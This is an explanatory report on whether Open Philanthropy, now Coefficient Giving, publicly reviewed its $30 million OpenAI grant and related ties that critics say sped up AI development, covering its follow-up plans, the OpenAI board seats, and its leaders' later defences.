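# How Open Philanthropy Has Publicly Accounted for Grants Linked to Faster AI Development

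## Which grants are in dispute, and what would count as accounting for them?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American organisation that studies causes, recommends grants and advises wealthy donors. It funds global health, farm animal welfare, housing reform and scientific research, and since 2015 it has been a leading funder of work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics say that some of its grants and personal ties sped up the development it considers dangerous. Its leaders and its main donor have responded in public, and the question is whether they reviewed their past decisions and changed later practice as a result, or defended those decisions.

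### The organisation and its people

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, said the couple instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to set up a separate project that other donors could also use. The project began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and later took the name Open Philanthropy. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), three months after announcing a $30 million grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI.

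Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and Open Philanthropy in 2014, and was Open Philanthropy's chief executive, then co-chief executive, until 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of Anthropic's co-founders, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who arrived more than a decade ago to research global public health, has been chief executive since 2023.

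Open Philanthropy recommended grants and Good Ventures paid for most of them, so Good Ventures also lists the OpenAI money as an award in *OpenAI — General Support*. In 2016, Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve every recommendation, as Karnofsky wrote in an Open Philanthropy essay on hits-based giving. A few people were therefore responsible for the decisions of that period, and most of them still speak in public.

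The funder's giving has since grown much larger. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put total giving at $7 billion by September 2026, with about $2 billion expected that year. At the end of November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the funder was raising its commitment to GiveWell-recommended charities to $4.5 billion over three years. AI receives a smaller share. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported $157 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The OpenAI grant is roughly 0.4% of the $7 billion, and it matters in the dispute because of what OpenAI later became.

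### The three disputed matters

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million in general support for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Critics say the grant strengthened an organisation that later sped up AI development.

Several people, including Karnofsky, advised Open Philanthropy, worked for it or received its grants, and later joined or founded AI companies. The dispute is over whether Open Philanthropy's money and network gave those companies talent and credibility.

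Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. In 2025, researchers left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Critics ask whether grants meant to inform the public about AI progress helped prepare the founders of a company that contributes to that progress.

### Why a faster arrival would be a harm

"Capabilities" are what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safe or controllable they are. "Acceleration" here means making powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. The worry is that capabilities will advance faster than safeguards. Companies profit quickly from better capabilities, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people, so competing companies underinvest in safety. Coefficient Giving (2025) made that argument when it announced its new name, and wrote of a "narrow window" for technical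 and policy safeguards. If safeguards take years of research and lawmaking, bringing powerful AI forward leaves less time to develop them.

The concern is with the faster development of general AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, not with speed as such. Coefficient Giving's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* describes grants to think tanks and researchers who want faster economic growth and better scientific institutions. The funder also counts among its successes the money it gave David Baker's laboratory from 2017 onwards to design proteins with AI.

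Open Philanthropy's early view on whether speeding up advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe was tentative, more so than its critics sometimes assume. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) set out early assumptions about which technologies to hasten and which to delay. It used a simplified model based on survey results and found that speeding up advanced AI "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to the most extreme catastrophes. Open Philanthropy published the finding with a warning that different estimates of a few very uncertain quantities could reverse it.

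Speeding up AI could raise or lower the overall risk of extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that powerful AI, if it goes well, would end them. Bringing AI forward by five years would then remove about half a percentage point of risk. If losing five years of preparation raised the risk from AI itself from 5% to 5.3%, the world would be slightly safer overall. If it raised that risk to 7%, the world would be much more dangerous. Someone defending a grant can therefore argue either that it did not speed up AI or that it did but this caused no great harm, and the two defences need different evidence.

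### How a grant can speed things up

A grant can speed up AI development most obviously by funding it. General support pays for whatever the recipient does, and when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the OpenAI grant, it wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art in AI research. How much the money sped up development depends on what would have happened without it. If another donor would have filled the gap within weeks, the effect is close to zero. If the laboratory would have hired fewer researchers or accepted worse terms from investors, the effect is larger, though it may still be small compared with everything else that drives the field.

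Effects on reputation are harder to measure. When a funder known for worrying about AI risk partners with a laboratory, it vouches for that laboratory, and people who share the worry may become more willing to work there. Open Philanthropy also expected reputational effects, but it mainly hoped that closeness to a leading laboratory would make safety work more legitimate and improve the careers open to researchers who wanted to do it. The endorsement can also make the laboratory's work outside safety look more responsible than it is.

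Grants can also be linked to faster AI development through the staff they train. The funder's early AI grants concentrated on institutions and on training people, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100, and the programme reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving cites as a success that alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A critic could call this free recruitment for those companies. Which view is right depends on what the staff do there and whether the companies would have moved more slowly without them.

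Research can also improve both control of AI and its capabilities. Methods that make a model reliably follow instructions reduce one kind of danger and also make the model a better product. Measurements of what models can do inform governments and the public, and they also show developers what to improve next. A funder therefore has to judge, for each grant, whether the research improves control more than capabilities, even when the work has "safety" in its title.

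### Hits-based giving and the reporting of harm

Hits-based giving means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will outweigh the failures. Karnofsky's 2016 essay said that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value, 500 deaths prevented, as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, so the funder would rate them as equally promising.

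In that example the worst result is zero. If the risky grant also had a 10% chance of causing 4,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 to 100. The funder's frequent comparison with venture capital leaves out this possibility. *Hits- or misses-based giving* points out that when a technology start-up fails, little happens beyond its investors losing money. A grant that speeds up a dangerous technology can harm people who never agreed to the bet. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 essay, does allow for such cases. It tells staff to weigh how much damage a badly misguided project could do and to aim for grants whose worst case is acceptable.

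A high tolerance for failure makes honest reporting more important, because a single bad result proves little. If nine grants in ten are supposed to fail, one failure is consistent with both excellent and poor judgement. Only a record of many results, including harmful ones, can show which it was, and outsiders do not have such a record. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question. The funder also has difficulty learning from its own high-risk grants. Its account of its lessons in the Stanford Social Innovation Review says that low-risk grants give quick feedback that lets a funder learn and adjust, while high-risk grants largely lack it.

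The funder admits to failures. Its guide to hits-based giving lists malaria research that has not yet saved lives and pandemic policy work that mostly failed to win the funding it sought. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 and then moved too slowly to prevent irreversible harm to children. In an appeal for more AI safety donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had blind spots and had been slow to expand technical safety research. These are real admissions, and the one about lead is specific and painful, but they concern grants that achieved too little or came too late. Admitting that a grant may have made the problem worse is different and harder.

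### Four tests

The tests below come from this report, and the funder never agreed to them. They measure the quality of a public account rather than that of the grant itself.

1. Did the funder answer the questions it set beforehand? Open Philanthropy published follow-up questions with the OpenAI grant, so there is a fixed standard for that case. Questions written in advance stop anyone from choosing, years later, the measure on which a grant looks best. Where people simply changed jobs there may be no such list. The nearest substitute is the set of forecasts that the funder says its grant investigators make and track.

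2. Did it show evidence that outsiders can check? Karnofsky's essay warned that public write-ups would often be neither exhaustive nor persuasive. It still promised readers the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and some idea of how they could reach a confident view of their own. Berger's remark to Smith that the early AI bets have "aged really well" falls short of that when taken alone. Berger also had something checkable to point to: OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety organisation that the funder helped to start, to analyse a breach by AI agents in July 2026.

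3. Did it consider the alleged harm itself? A funder can show that a grant bought influence, good research or useful friendships without ever addressing whether it made powerful AI arrive sooner. To pass, an account has to take up acceleration directly, say what would probably have happened without the grant, and weigh the result against the benefits. It need not produce a precise number.

4. Did later practice change in a way that can be traced to the finding? Timing is not enough. In October 2026, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder made it standard practice to give away any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The stated reason is to keep its AI policy work independent. That is a change of practice close to the subject, but it does not come from a finding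 that an earlier grant sped up AI.

A review of a sound grant can pass all four. It may answer the original questions, publish its evidence, examine acceleration seriously and conclude that the decision was right, in which case it follows that the funder should carry on as before. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because a decision can be sound ex ante, judged by what people could know when they made it, and still turn out badly ex post, judged by what happened. A good account separates these two judgments, because a funder that was merely unlucky has less to change than one that ignored a warning.

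A grant can fail a test even if staff reviewed it thoroughly, because they may have kept the result private to protect a grantee's confidences or because writing for the public takes time. A private review can still improve later grants, but it doesn't let other funders learn from the case or let critics correct the reasoning. Karnofsky's essay gave both as reasons for being open.

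## What did Open Philanthropy promise to check when it funded OpenAI?

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the OpenAI grant, the questions it planned to revisit, and a plan for reviewing the result. It said it did so largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure. The staff member who investigated the grant checked the page but did not write it, and OpenAI staff reviewed it before publication. A grantee's review catches factual errors but also makes frank criticism of the grantee less likely, so the page is best read as the case that both sides were content to make in public.

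### A partnership with money attached

Open Philanthropy was to pay the $30 million in three yearly payments of $10 million. As a board member, Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

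OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. A grant for safety research alone is therefore the natural comparison. Open Philanthropy did not explain why this narrower grant would have been worse, though from its wider argument it seems to have wanted a say in how the whole organisation behaved.

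Open Philanthropy argued that a few organisations in industry were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. These organisations were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought they would probably be essential for making safety research feasible, giving it legitimacy, and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed close. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted the description best, and it wanted to be close to at least one of them. OpenAI appealed because its leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's values while starting from different assumptions.

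Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It added that general support would probably be beneficial on its own. Since that support would mostly pay for capabilities research, Open Philanthropy was in effect judging that more capabilities research was probably good even without a board seat.

The size of the OpenAI grant also needed explaining. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $11 million in AI grants for 2016, the largest being $5.56 million to start a research centre at Berkeley. He guessed that 2017 giving in each main cause would be broadly similar. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, he reported about $40 million in AI grants, including $30 million for OpenAI and $6.5 million for three technical safety research grants.

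Open Philanthropy said that communicating its full thinking on the size would be "prohibitively difficult", and offered some notes instead:

- It considered AI risk an outstanding cause, and so a good place for a large hits-based bet.
- Work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
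- Nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory was worth more than any single line of research.
- OpenAI's importance to the whole field would help the funder build a community able to respond to many possible futures.
- OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one donor.

### Acceleration and the disclosed ties

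The main text of the page never discusses faster AI development as a possible downside of the grant. The closest it comes is a passage about openness. When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. But the passage is about who has access to breakthroughs, and a lab that keeps its discoveries secret can still speed up the development of powerful AI.

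Staff may well have discussed acceleration in private. They also had a reason not to worry much about it, because in the organisation's 2015 model faster AI could reduce overall risk. If that was their reasoning, they left it out of the public case for the grant, so readers could not test it against what happened later.

The page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. These disclosures were unusually candid. They matter because Open Philanthropy based its judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates "in large part" on its technical advisers' views, and at least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. The page does not identify the advisers behind that judgement. Staff also consulted other AI laboratories and safety-focused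 organisations, which offered some independent check, but Open Philanthropy did not report what they thought of the grant.

### The follow-up plan

Open Philanthropy listed three key questions for follow-up:

- Had the partnership led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Did OpenAI still seem to be one of the few leading AI research groups, judged by its talent and its likelihood of progress towards transformative AI?
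- How closely did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on key issues about the risks of advanced AI?

Open Philanthropy's staff planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year term, when they would consider renewing the grant. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. The "and/or" makes the standard loose, because a lab that was currently increasing AI risk could still qualify if Open Philanthropy believed its own involvement was helping the lab improve.

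The plan does not mention acceleration, although a reviewer could have considered it. Judging whether OpenAI was a positive force would have meant weighing its safety work against the effects of everything else it did, which the plan allowed but did not require.

Open Philanthropy planned to conduct the reviews but did not promise to publish them. It thought both organisations would likely share more of their thinking as their views evolved. In September 2016, however, it had already said that publishing the reasoning behind every decision was no longer an appropriate goal for it. Not publishing a review would therefore not break a promise, but it would leave the public unable to see how the plan turned out.

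### What the funder published afterwards

A year into the grant, Open Philanthropy changed its general approach to following up on grants. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that staff had once expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results. They had since concluded that tracking single grants closely taught them little when most were long shots. Instead, a staff member would call the grantee about every six months and record internally any updates, lessons and impact, which was explicitly defined to include making the world worse.

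The new policy still provided for a fuller account in two cases. Staff would prioritize publishing especially informative results, such as unusually clear or large lessons. When a grant came up for renewal, the investigator would try to answer the original investigation's questions and score its predictions. Open Philanthropy's grants database showed no second grant to OpenAI by mid-2022. If staff decided early on not to renew, they may never have reached the step that would have answered the 2017 questions.

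The same post includes short public accounts of other grants, and a few similar paragraphs on OpenAI would have helped a lot. Davis reported that a programme to help Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the United States had reached 58 people against a goal of 150, gave the reasons, and said the funder had not renewed it. The post also claimed a large success for $3 million of grants for campaigns against battery cages, but warned that much or all of it might have happened anyway.

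The annual reviews contain nothing similar, though the one from March 2018 comes closest. In it Karnofsky listed the grant and reported that staff had completed an internal "portfolio review" of the AI grants, covering impact, lessons and expectations, and might publish a summary later. OpenAI had received three quarters of the AI money in the year under review, so the portfolio review very likely covered its grant. This is the best public sign that something like the first yearly check took place, though the grant was less than a year old.

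The public record of follow-up then becomes sparse. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* mentioned new portfolio reviews for criminal justice and farm animal welfare, whose summaries were not yet published, but none for AI. It also announced an internal team to assess the funder's impact with some independence from the staff who made the grants. The OpenAI grant's three-year term ended in 2020. In May of that year, his *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported that the team had finished one major case study and was working on several shorter ones. All were internal, in many cases because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. A year later, his *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* said the organisation had "temporarily deprioritized" the work after staff changes and a shift towards finding new causes.

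None of those three posts mentions OpenAI, nor do Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* and Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) mentions OpenAI as a developer of risky models and a user of tests that grantees had built, but not as a former grantee. Coefficient Giving's summary of its March 2026 letter does not discuss the grant. Good Ventures' notice of the award repeats the case for partnership but leaves out the follow-up questions.

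At least one outsider has also looked for the review. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, reported finding it on neither the funder's website nor the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many of the funder's staff use. A reader would expect to find the review or a link to it in one of those places, though they don't include everything the funder has published.

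The gap has ordinary explanations. The 2018 policy change applied to every grant, so it doesn't suggest that anyone singled out OpenAI. Karnofsky, who wrote or co-wrote the annual reviews until 2022, sat on OpenAI's board for most of that time, and a director cannot freely publish what he learns in board meetings. Open Philanthropy could also have decided not to renew the grant without reaching a negative verdict, because OpenAI had much less need of a philanthropist after it set up a limited-profit company in 2019 that could raise money from investors.

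Still, Open Philanthropy did carry out more demanding reviews of other grants and told the public about them. In their 2022 post, Karnofsky and Berger described a new assessment of its housing grants, which concluded that the returns were well above the funder's usual standard. They said they had also commissioned an outside review of that analysis. The OpenAI grant was large and unusual enough to deserve a public explanation in 2017, and its results deserved one for the same reasons.

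### The board seat, from Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. During that time, OpenAI created a limited-profit company, which the non-profit's board continued to control. His seat was meant to influence governance decisions like this one, but little is public about what he argued for or what would have been different without him.

Karnofsky's position on OpenAI's board became awkward when the Amodeis left to start Anthropic, because the ties disclosed in 2017 were now ties to a competitor. He left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest arising from his marriage. Christiano left OpenAI in the same period. By the end of 2021, everyone named in the 2017 disclosure had left OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had lost its most direct connections there.

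Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. She had been on Open Philanthropy's staff, and in 2017 Karnofsky had listed her among those working part of their time on AI risk. She then moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, which Open Philanthropy had launched with its largest AI recommendation of 2018. The grant page named Karnofsky to the board seat and made no provision for a successor, and he later described it in an interview as a seat for a few years. There is therefore little formal basis for saying that Toner inherited the funder's seat, as people often do because of her history with Open Philanthropy. She was an independent director, and her votes were not Open Philanthropy's decisions.

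The seat had more influence under Toner than under Karnofsky because the board had shrunk. It had nine members shortly before Karnofsky left. Three others left in 2023, leaving six: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Without Toner's vote, the other three would have made up only half the board. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

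Much of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit that produced sworn testimony from several people involved in the dismissal. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued Altman and others. According to Fortune (2026), he alleged that they had turned to making money behind his back.

That testimony suggests that the push against Altman did not start with anyone connected to Open Philanthropy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors. Toner's board seat therefore gave her access to the complaint and a vote that mattered, but the complaint came from Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder.

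Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* that the two former directors who testified at the trial in May 2026 described concerns about Altman's honesty. On the same day, three witnesses, including a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and a former safety employee, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyer later said to Altman that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and the former technology chief Mira Murati had all testified that he had misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said and did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

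The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors were deciding Musk's legal claims, so their verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's board, had examined that question more directly. It concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, that Altman's conduct did not require it, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so the finding is limited evidence, but it does count against any claim that the seat enabled an attempt to slow OpenAI down.

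### What public evidence now answers the three questions

**Did the partnership change OpenAI, or the funder's thinking?** There is little evidence that it changed OpenAI. There is almost no public record of Karnofsky changing a decision during his four years on the board. OpenAI did produce safety research in that period, but much of it might have happened without the partnership, because OpenAI had approached the funder for money to do such research and Amodei and Christiano already worked there. Toner said in her deposition that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live notes. This is evidence of modest improvement, but it doesn't show whether her seat contributed to it.

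The people who held the board seat also knew less about the company than the 2017 plan implied. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If directors were not told about such a major launch, a single director had limited means of overseeing the company's safety. The seat clearly mattered in only one large, visible act, the dismissal of Sam Altman, which OpenAI reversed within a week.

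The annual reviews do not attribute any change in Open Philanthropy's own thinking to the partnership. Open Philanthropy may have learned a lot privately, since it said on the 2017 page that it expected closeness to OpenAI to improve its understanding of the whole field. Karnofsky and others gave some of their verdicts in later interviews, but these are recollections and do not replace the yearly reviews that Open Philanthropy planned.

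**Is OpenAI still one of the few leading groups?** Yes, it clearly is. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for forecasting, when OpenAI was little more than a year old, that it might become extraordinarily important. OpenAI's lead made a seat on its board more valuable, which strengthened the case for the partnership. But people worried about acceleration would count that lead against the grant, because it is what critics have in mind when they say the grant helped speed up AI development. A reviewer could have recorded OpenAI's progress as good news for the grant without ever asking whether that progress was dangerous.

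**Do the funder and OpenAI's leaders agree about the risks?** In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leadership as highly aligned with its own values. The people it knew best left in 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 a former Open Philanthropy employee voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. These events make the 2017 description hard to defend for the leaders who remained. But they aren't direct evidence of disagreement about AI risk, because the directors' stated complaint was about candour. Open Philanthropy could have answered this question in a few sentences, but it didn't try to in any of its annual reviews from 2018 to 2023.

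The two tests for renewal are harder for outsiders to apply. Whether OpenAI was a significant positive force depends on how one weighs its safety research against its part in the race to build more powerful systems, and Open Philanthropy never published such a comparison. Whether the funder's involvement was tangibly helping depends mostly on what happened in board meetings. The review was due in 2020, before the founding of Anthropic, the release of ChatGPT and the attempt to remove Altman, so a favourable conclusion could have been reasonable then and still look poor today. Karnofsky had by then spent three years on OpenAI's board and was better placed than anyone else at the funder to say whether the partnership was working.

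## Do Open Philanthropy's leaders think the OpenAI grant was a mistake?

In their main public remarks on the grant, neither Karnofsky nor Moskovitz calls it a mistake. Karnofsky has defended it. Moskovitz has argued that it did not speed OpenAI up, though he said in 2025 that he had not decided how to think about backing organisations that make AI more capable. Both were speaking informally, in interviews and forum comments, rather than presenting the results of a review.

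### Karnofsky's defence in 2023

Karnofsky gave his fullest verdict in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a podcast interview released on 3 January 2023, when he was still co-chief executive. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how he thought about the risk that some of his giving might do harm, and mentioned the OpenAI grant as a case that people had raised. The exchange lasts about three and a half minutes in an interview of almost two hours.

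The two men probably spoke before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Karnofsky named Sam Bankman-Fried, without any caveat, among the billionaires who wanted to do as much good as possible, which he probably wouldn't have done after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed early that month. If they did speak before the release, Karnofsky's judgment of OpenAI didn't take into account ChatGPT, the product that did most to set off commercial competition in AI.

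Karnofsky began with Open Philanthropy's general policy, which is to make grants whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, leaning a little towards caution about the harms. Before making a large grant or entering a new field, staff try hard to understand what could go wrong, until more research would add little. If the benefits still seem larger, they usually go ahead. Karnofsky thought it would be "irresponsible and uncooperative" to act on a theory that a bit more homework would have shown to be wrong. But he also said that every philanthropist causes some unintended harm, and that avoiding harm at all costs was not the goal.

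This is an ex ante standard, based on whether the funder researched the grant properly before making it. It is reasonable for a funder that expects many failures. Applying it to the OpenAI grant requires knowing what staff concluded about acceleration before they recommended the money. Open Philanthropy did not discuss that in its 2017 public case for the grant, and Karnofsky did not explain it in the interview.

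He then said that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it advanced AI and added to the hype, which leaves less time to prepare. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal. But he thought that OpenAI had also done a number of good things and set some important precedents, and that it was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and he called the question highly debatable.

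Finally, he distinguished the grant from the company. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought doing so had been important and beneficial. He did not say what the benefits were or name any of the good things and precedents he had credited to OpenAI, and Patel moved on to ethics without asking about them.

The published transcript of the interview garbles Karnofsky's overall verdict on the grant. It has him saying "I don't look back on that grant as one of the better grants" and then, a few words later, "not one of the worse ones". He was calling it one of the funder's better grants if "don't" is a transcription error, or placing it somewhere in the middle if a word such as "but" has dropped out. The sentence therefore can't show how highly he rated the grant, though on either reading he was not counting it among the worst.

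It makes sense to judge the grant separately from the company. The grant could have been good even if OpenAI is harmful overall, provided the board seat made the company somewhat safer than it would otherwise have been, and it could have been poor even if OpenAI is good for the world, if the money sped up its work and the seat achieved little. Karnofsky's comparison with the company that might have existed instead helps to judge whether the world is better off with OpenAI in it. To judge the grant, he would have had to compare OpenAI as it was with OpenAI without the $30 million and without him on the board, which very few other people could have attempted from experience.

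### A fuller argument from outside

Six months later, people with no formal responsibility for the grant had a more explicit argument about it. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what would have happened if funders worried about AI risk had not backed the leading laboratories. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds.)

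Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy helped start, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best the funder had ever made. He thought the board seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI and had led the company to put more emphasis on alignment. Another reader, Nick Laing, objected that this left out the most important possible harm, which was speeding up a dangerous race. He wrote that even a 0.001% contribution to that could have made the grant strongly negative overall.

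Greenblatt replied that he would gladly accept the grant making the whole race 0.001% faster if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was probably far larger. Laing's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the 5% gain, but he admitted that a decent argument could change his mind. Neither had evidence for his numbers, but their exchange showed that the judgement depends on how much faster and how much safer the grant made AI development, and on how to weigh one against the other. In his answer to Patel, Karnofsky mentioned both effects but didn't give even a rough estimate of either.

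Greenblatt also raised a harm that Karnofsky had not mentioned. The grant may have served as an endorsement that drew people from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to jobs at OpenAI. Greenblatt guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, a larger estimate than most people he talked to would give. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there. If it accounted for one in twenty of them, and each had contributed equally, his range would imply that the grant brought advanced AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. Greenblatt thought their presence was probably good on balance, because of the safety work they did and the influence they gained.

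Laing said he would like to know what Karnofsky thought of the grant, and another reader posted the passage from the Patel interview. Laing concluded that Karnofsky was very uncertain whether the grant had been positive or negative. That overstates Karnofsky's doubt, because he called the effect of OpenAI debatable but rejected the claim that the grant had done more harm than good, adding only "but I don't know". Still, his answer explained little, and an interested reader could come away without a clear idea of the funder's view.

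### What the board seat achieved

Moskovitz discussed this in forum comments written before May 2024, after someone asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence on OpenAI's board. He was not sure what he could legally share. He said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and urging OpenAI's other leaders to seriously consider them. He also said it is hard to establish what any one director has changed.

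That is true of most boards, since a decision usually has several supporters and a director's best work may be getting a bad proposal dropped before a vote. Even so, Moskovitz's comment describes what Karnofsky tried to do and doesn't mention any result. Open Philanthropy's first follow-up question in 2017 was whether the partnership led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities. Encouraging people to think about safety might have led to such differences, but Moskovitz gave no example.

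His comments are the closest thing to public evidence that someone looked back at the decision. He wrote that he had reread some of the correspondence from around 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky, which led him to argue that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Rereading old correspondence is a good way to guard against hindsight because it shows what people believed at the time. However, he did not publish the correspondence, and Karnofsky had championed the grant and held the board seat.

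A stronger claim about the benefits is only hearsay. A commenter in the same forum discussion recalled that Ajeya Cotra, then one of Open Philanthropy's main thinkers on AI, once said that the grant led to positive changes and that in retrospect she did not think it was a bad decision. According to the commenter, a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing the changes. The commenter did not say when or where she said this.

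Cotra's opinion would carry some weight. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced her in an interview as having worked on AI research and strategy since 2018 and led the funder's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. She therefore took up the subject after the grant was made, and had less reason than Karnofsky to defend it. But she never sat on OpenAI's board, so her view of what happened there would presumably rest largely on what colleagues had told her.

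### Two kinds of silence

The reason attributed to Cotra was a promise of secrecy, which is different from a promise not to criticise. A non-disclosure agreement keeps back good news as well as bad, while a non-disparagement agreement keeps back only the bad and so makes the public record too favourable. If confidentiality is what limits Open Philanthropy's account, real benefits may be hidden along with real failures. If people had promised not to criticise OpenAI, their praise would deserve less trust.

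OpenAI had departing employees promise not to make disparaging statements meant to harm its reputation, and to keep the agreement itself secret "now and forever". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post, quotes these terms, which the journalist Kelsey Piper had just made public. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Because they could not reveal that they had signed, outsiders could easily mistake their silence for a lack of complaints.

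Confidentiality agreements may restrict people more than non-disparagement agreements do. A former employee who had signed a non-disparagement agreement replied to the post that ordinary confidentiality agreements already prevent criticism based on anything seen inside a company. The non-disparagement agreement further restricts only criticism based on public information. The former employee had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said that wanting to stay on good terms with labs was another strong reason to keep quiet.

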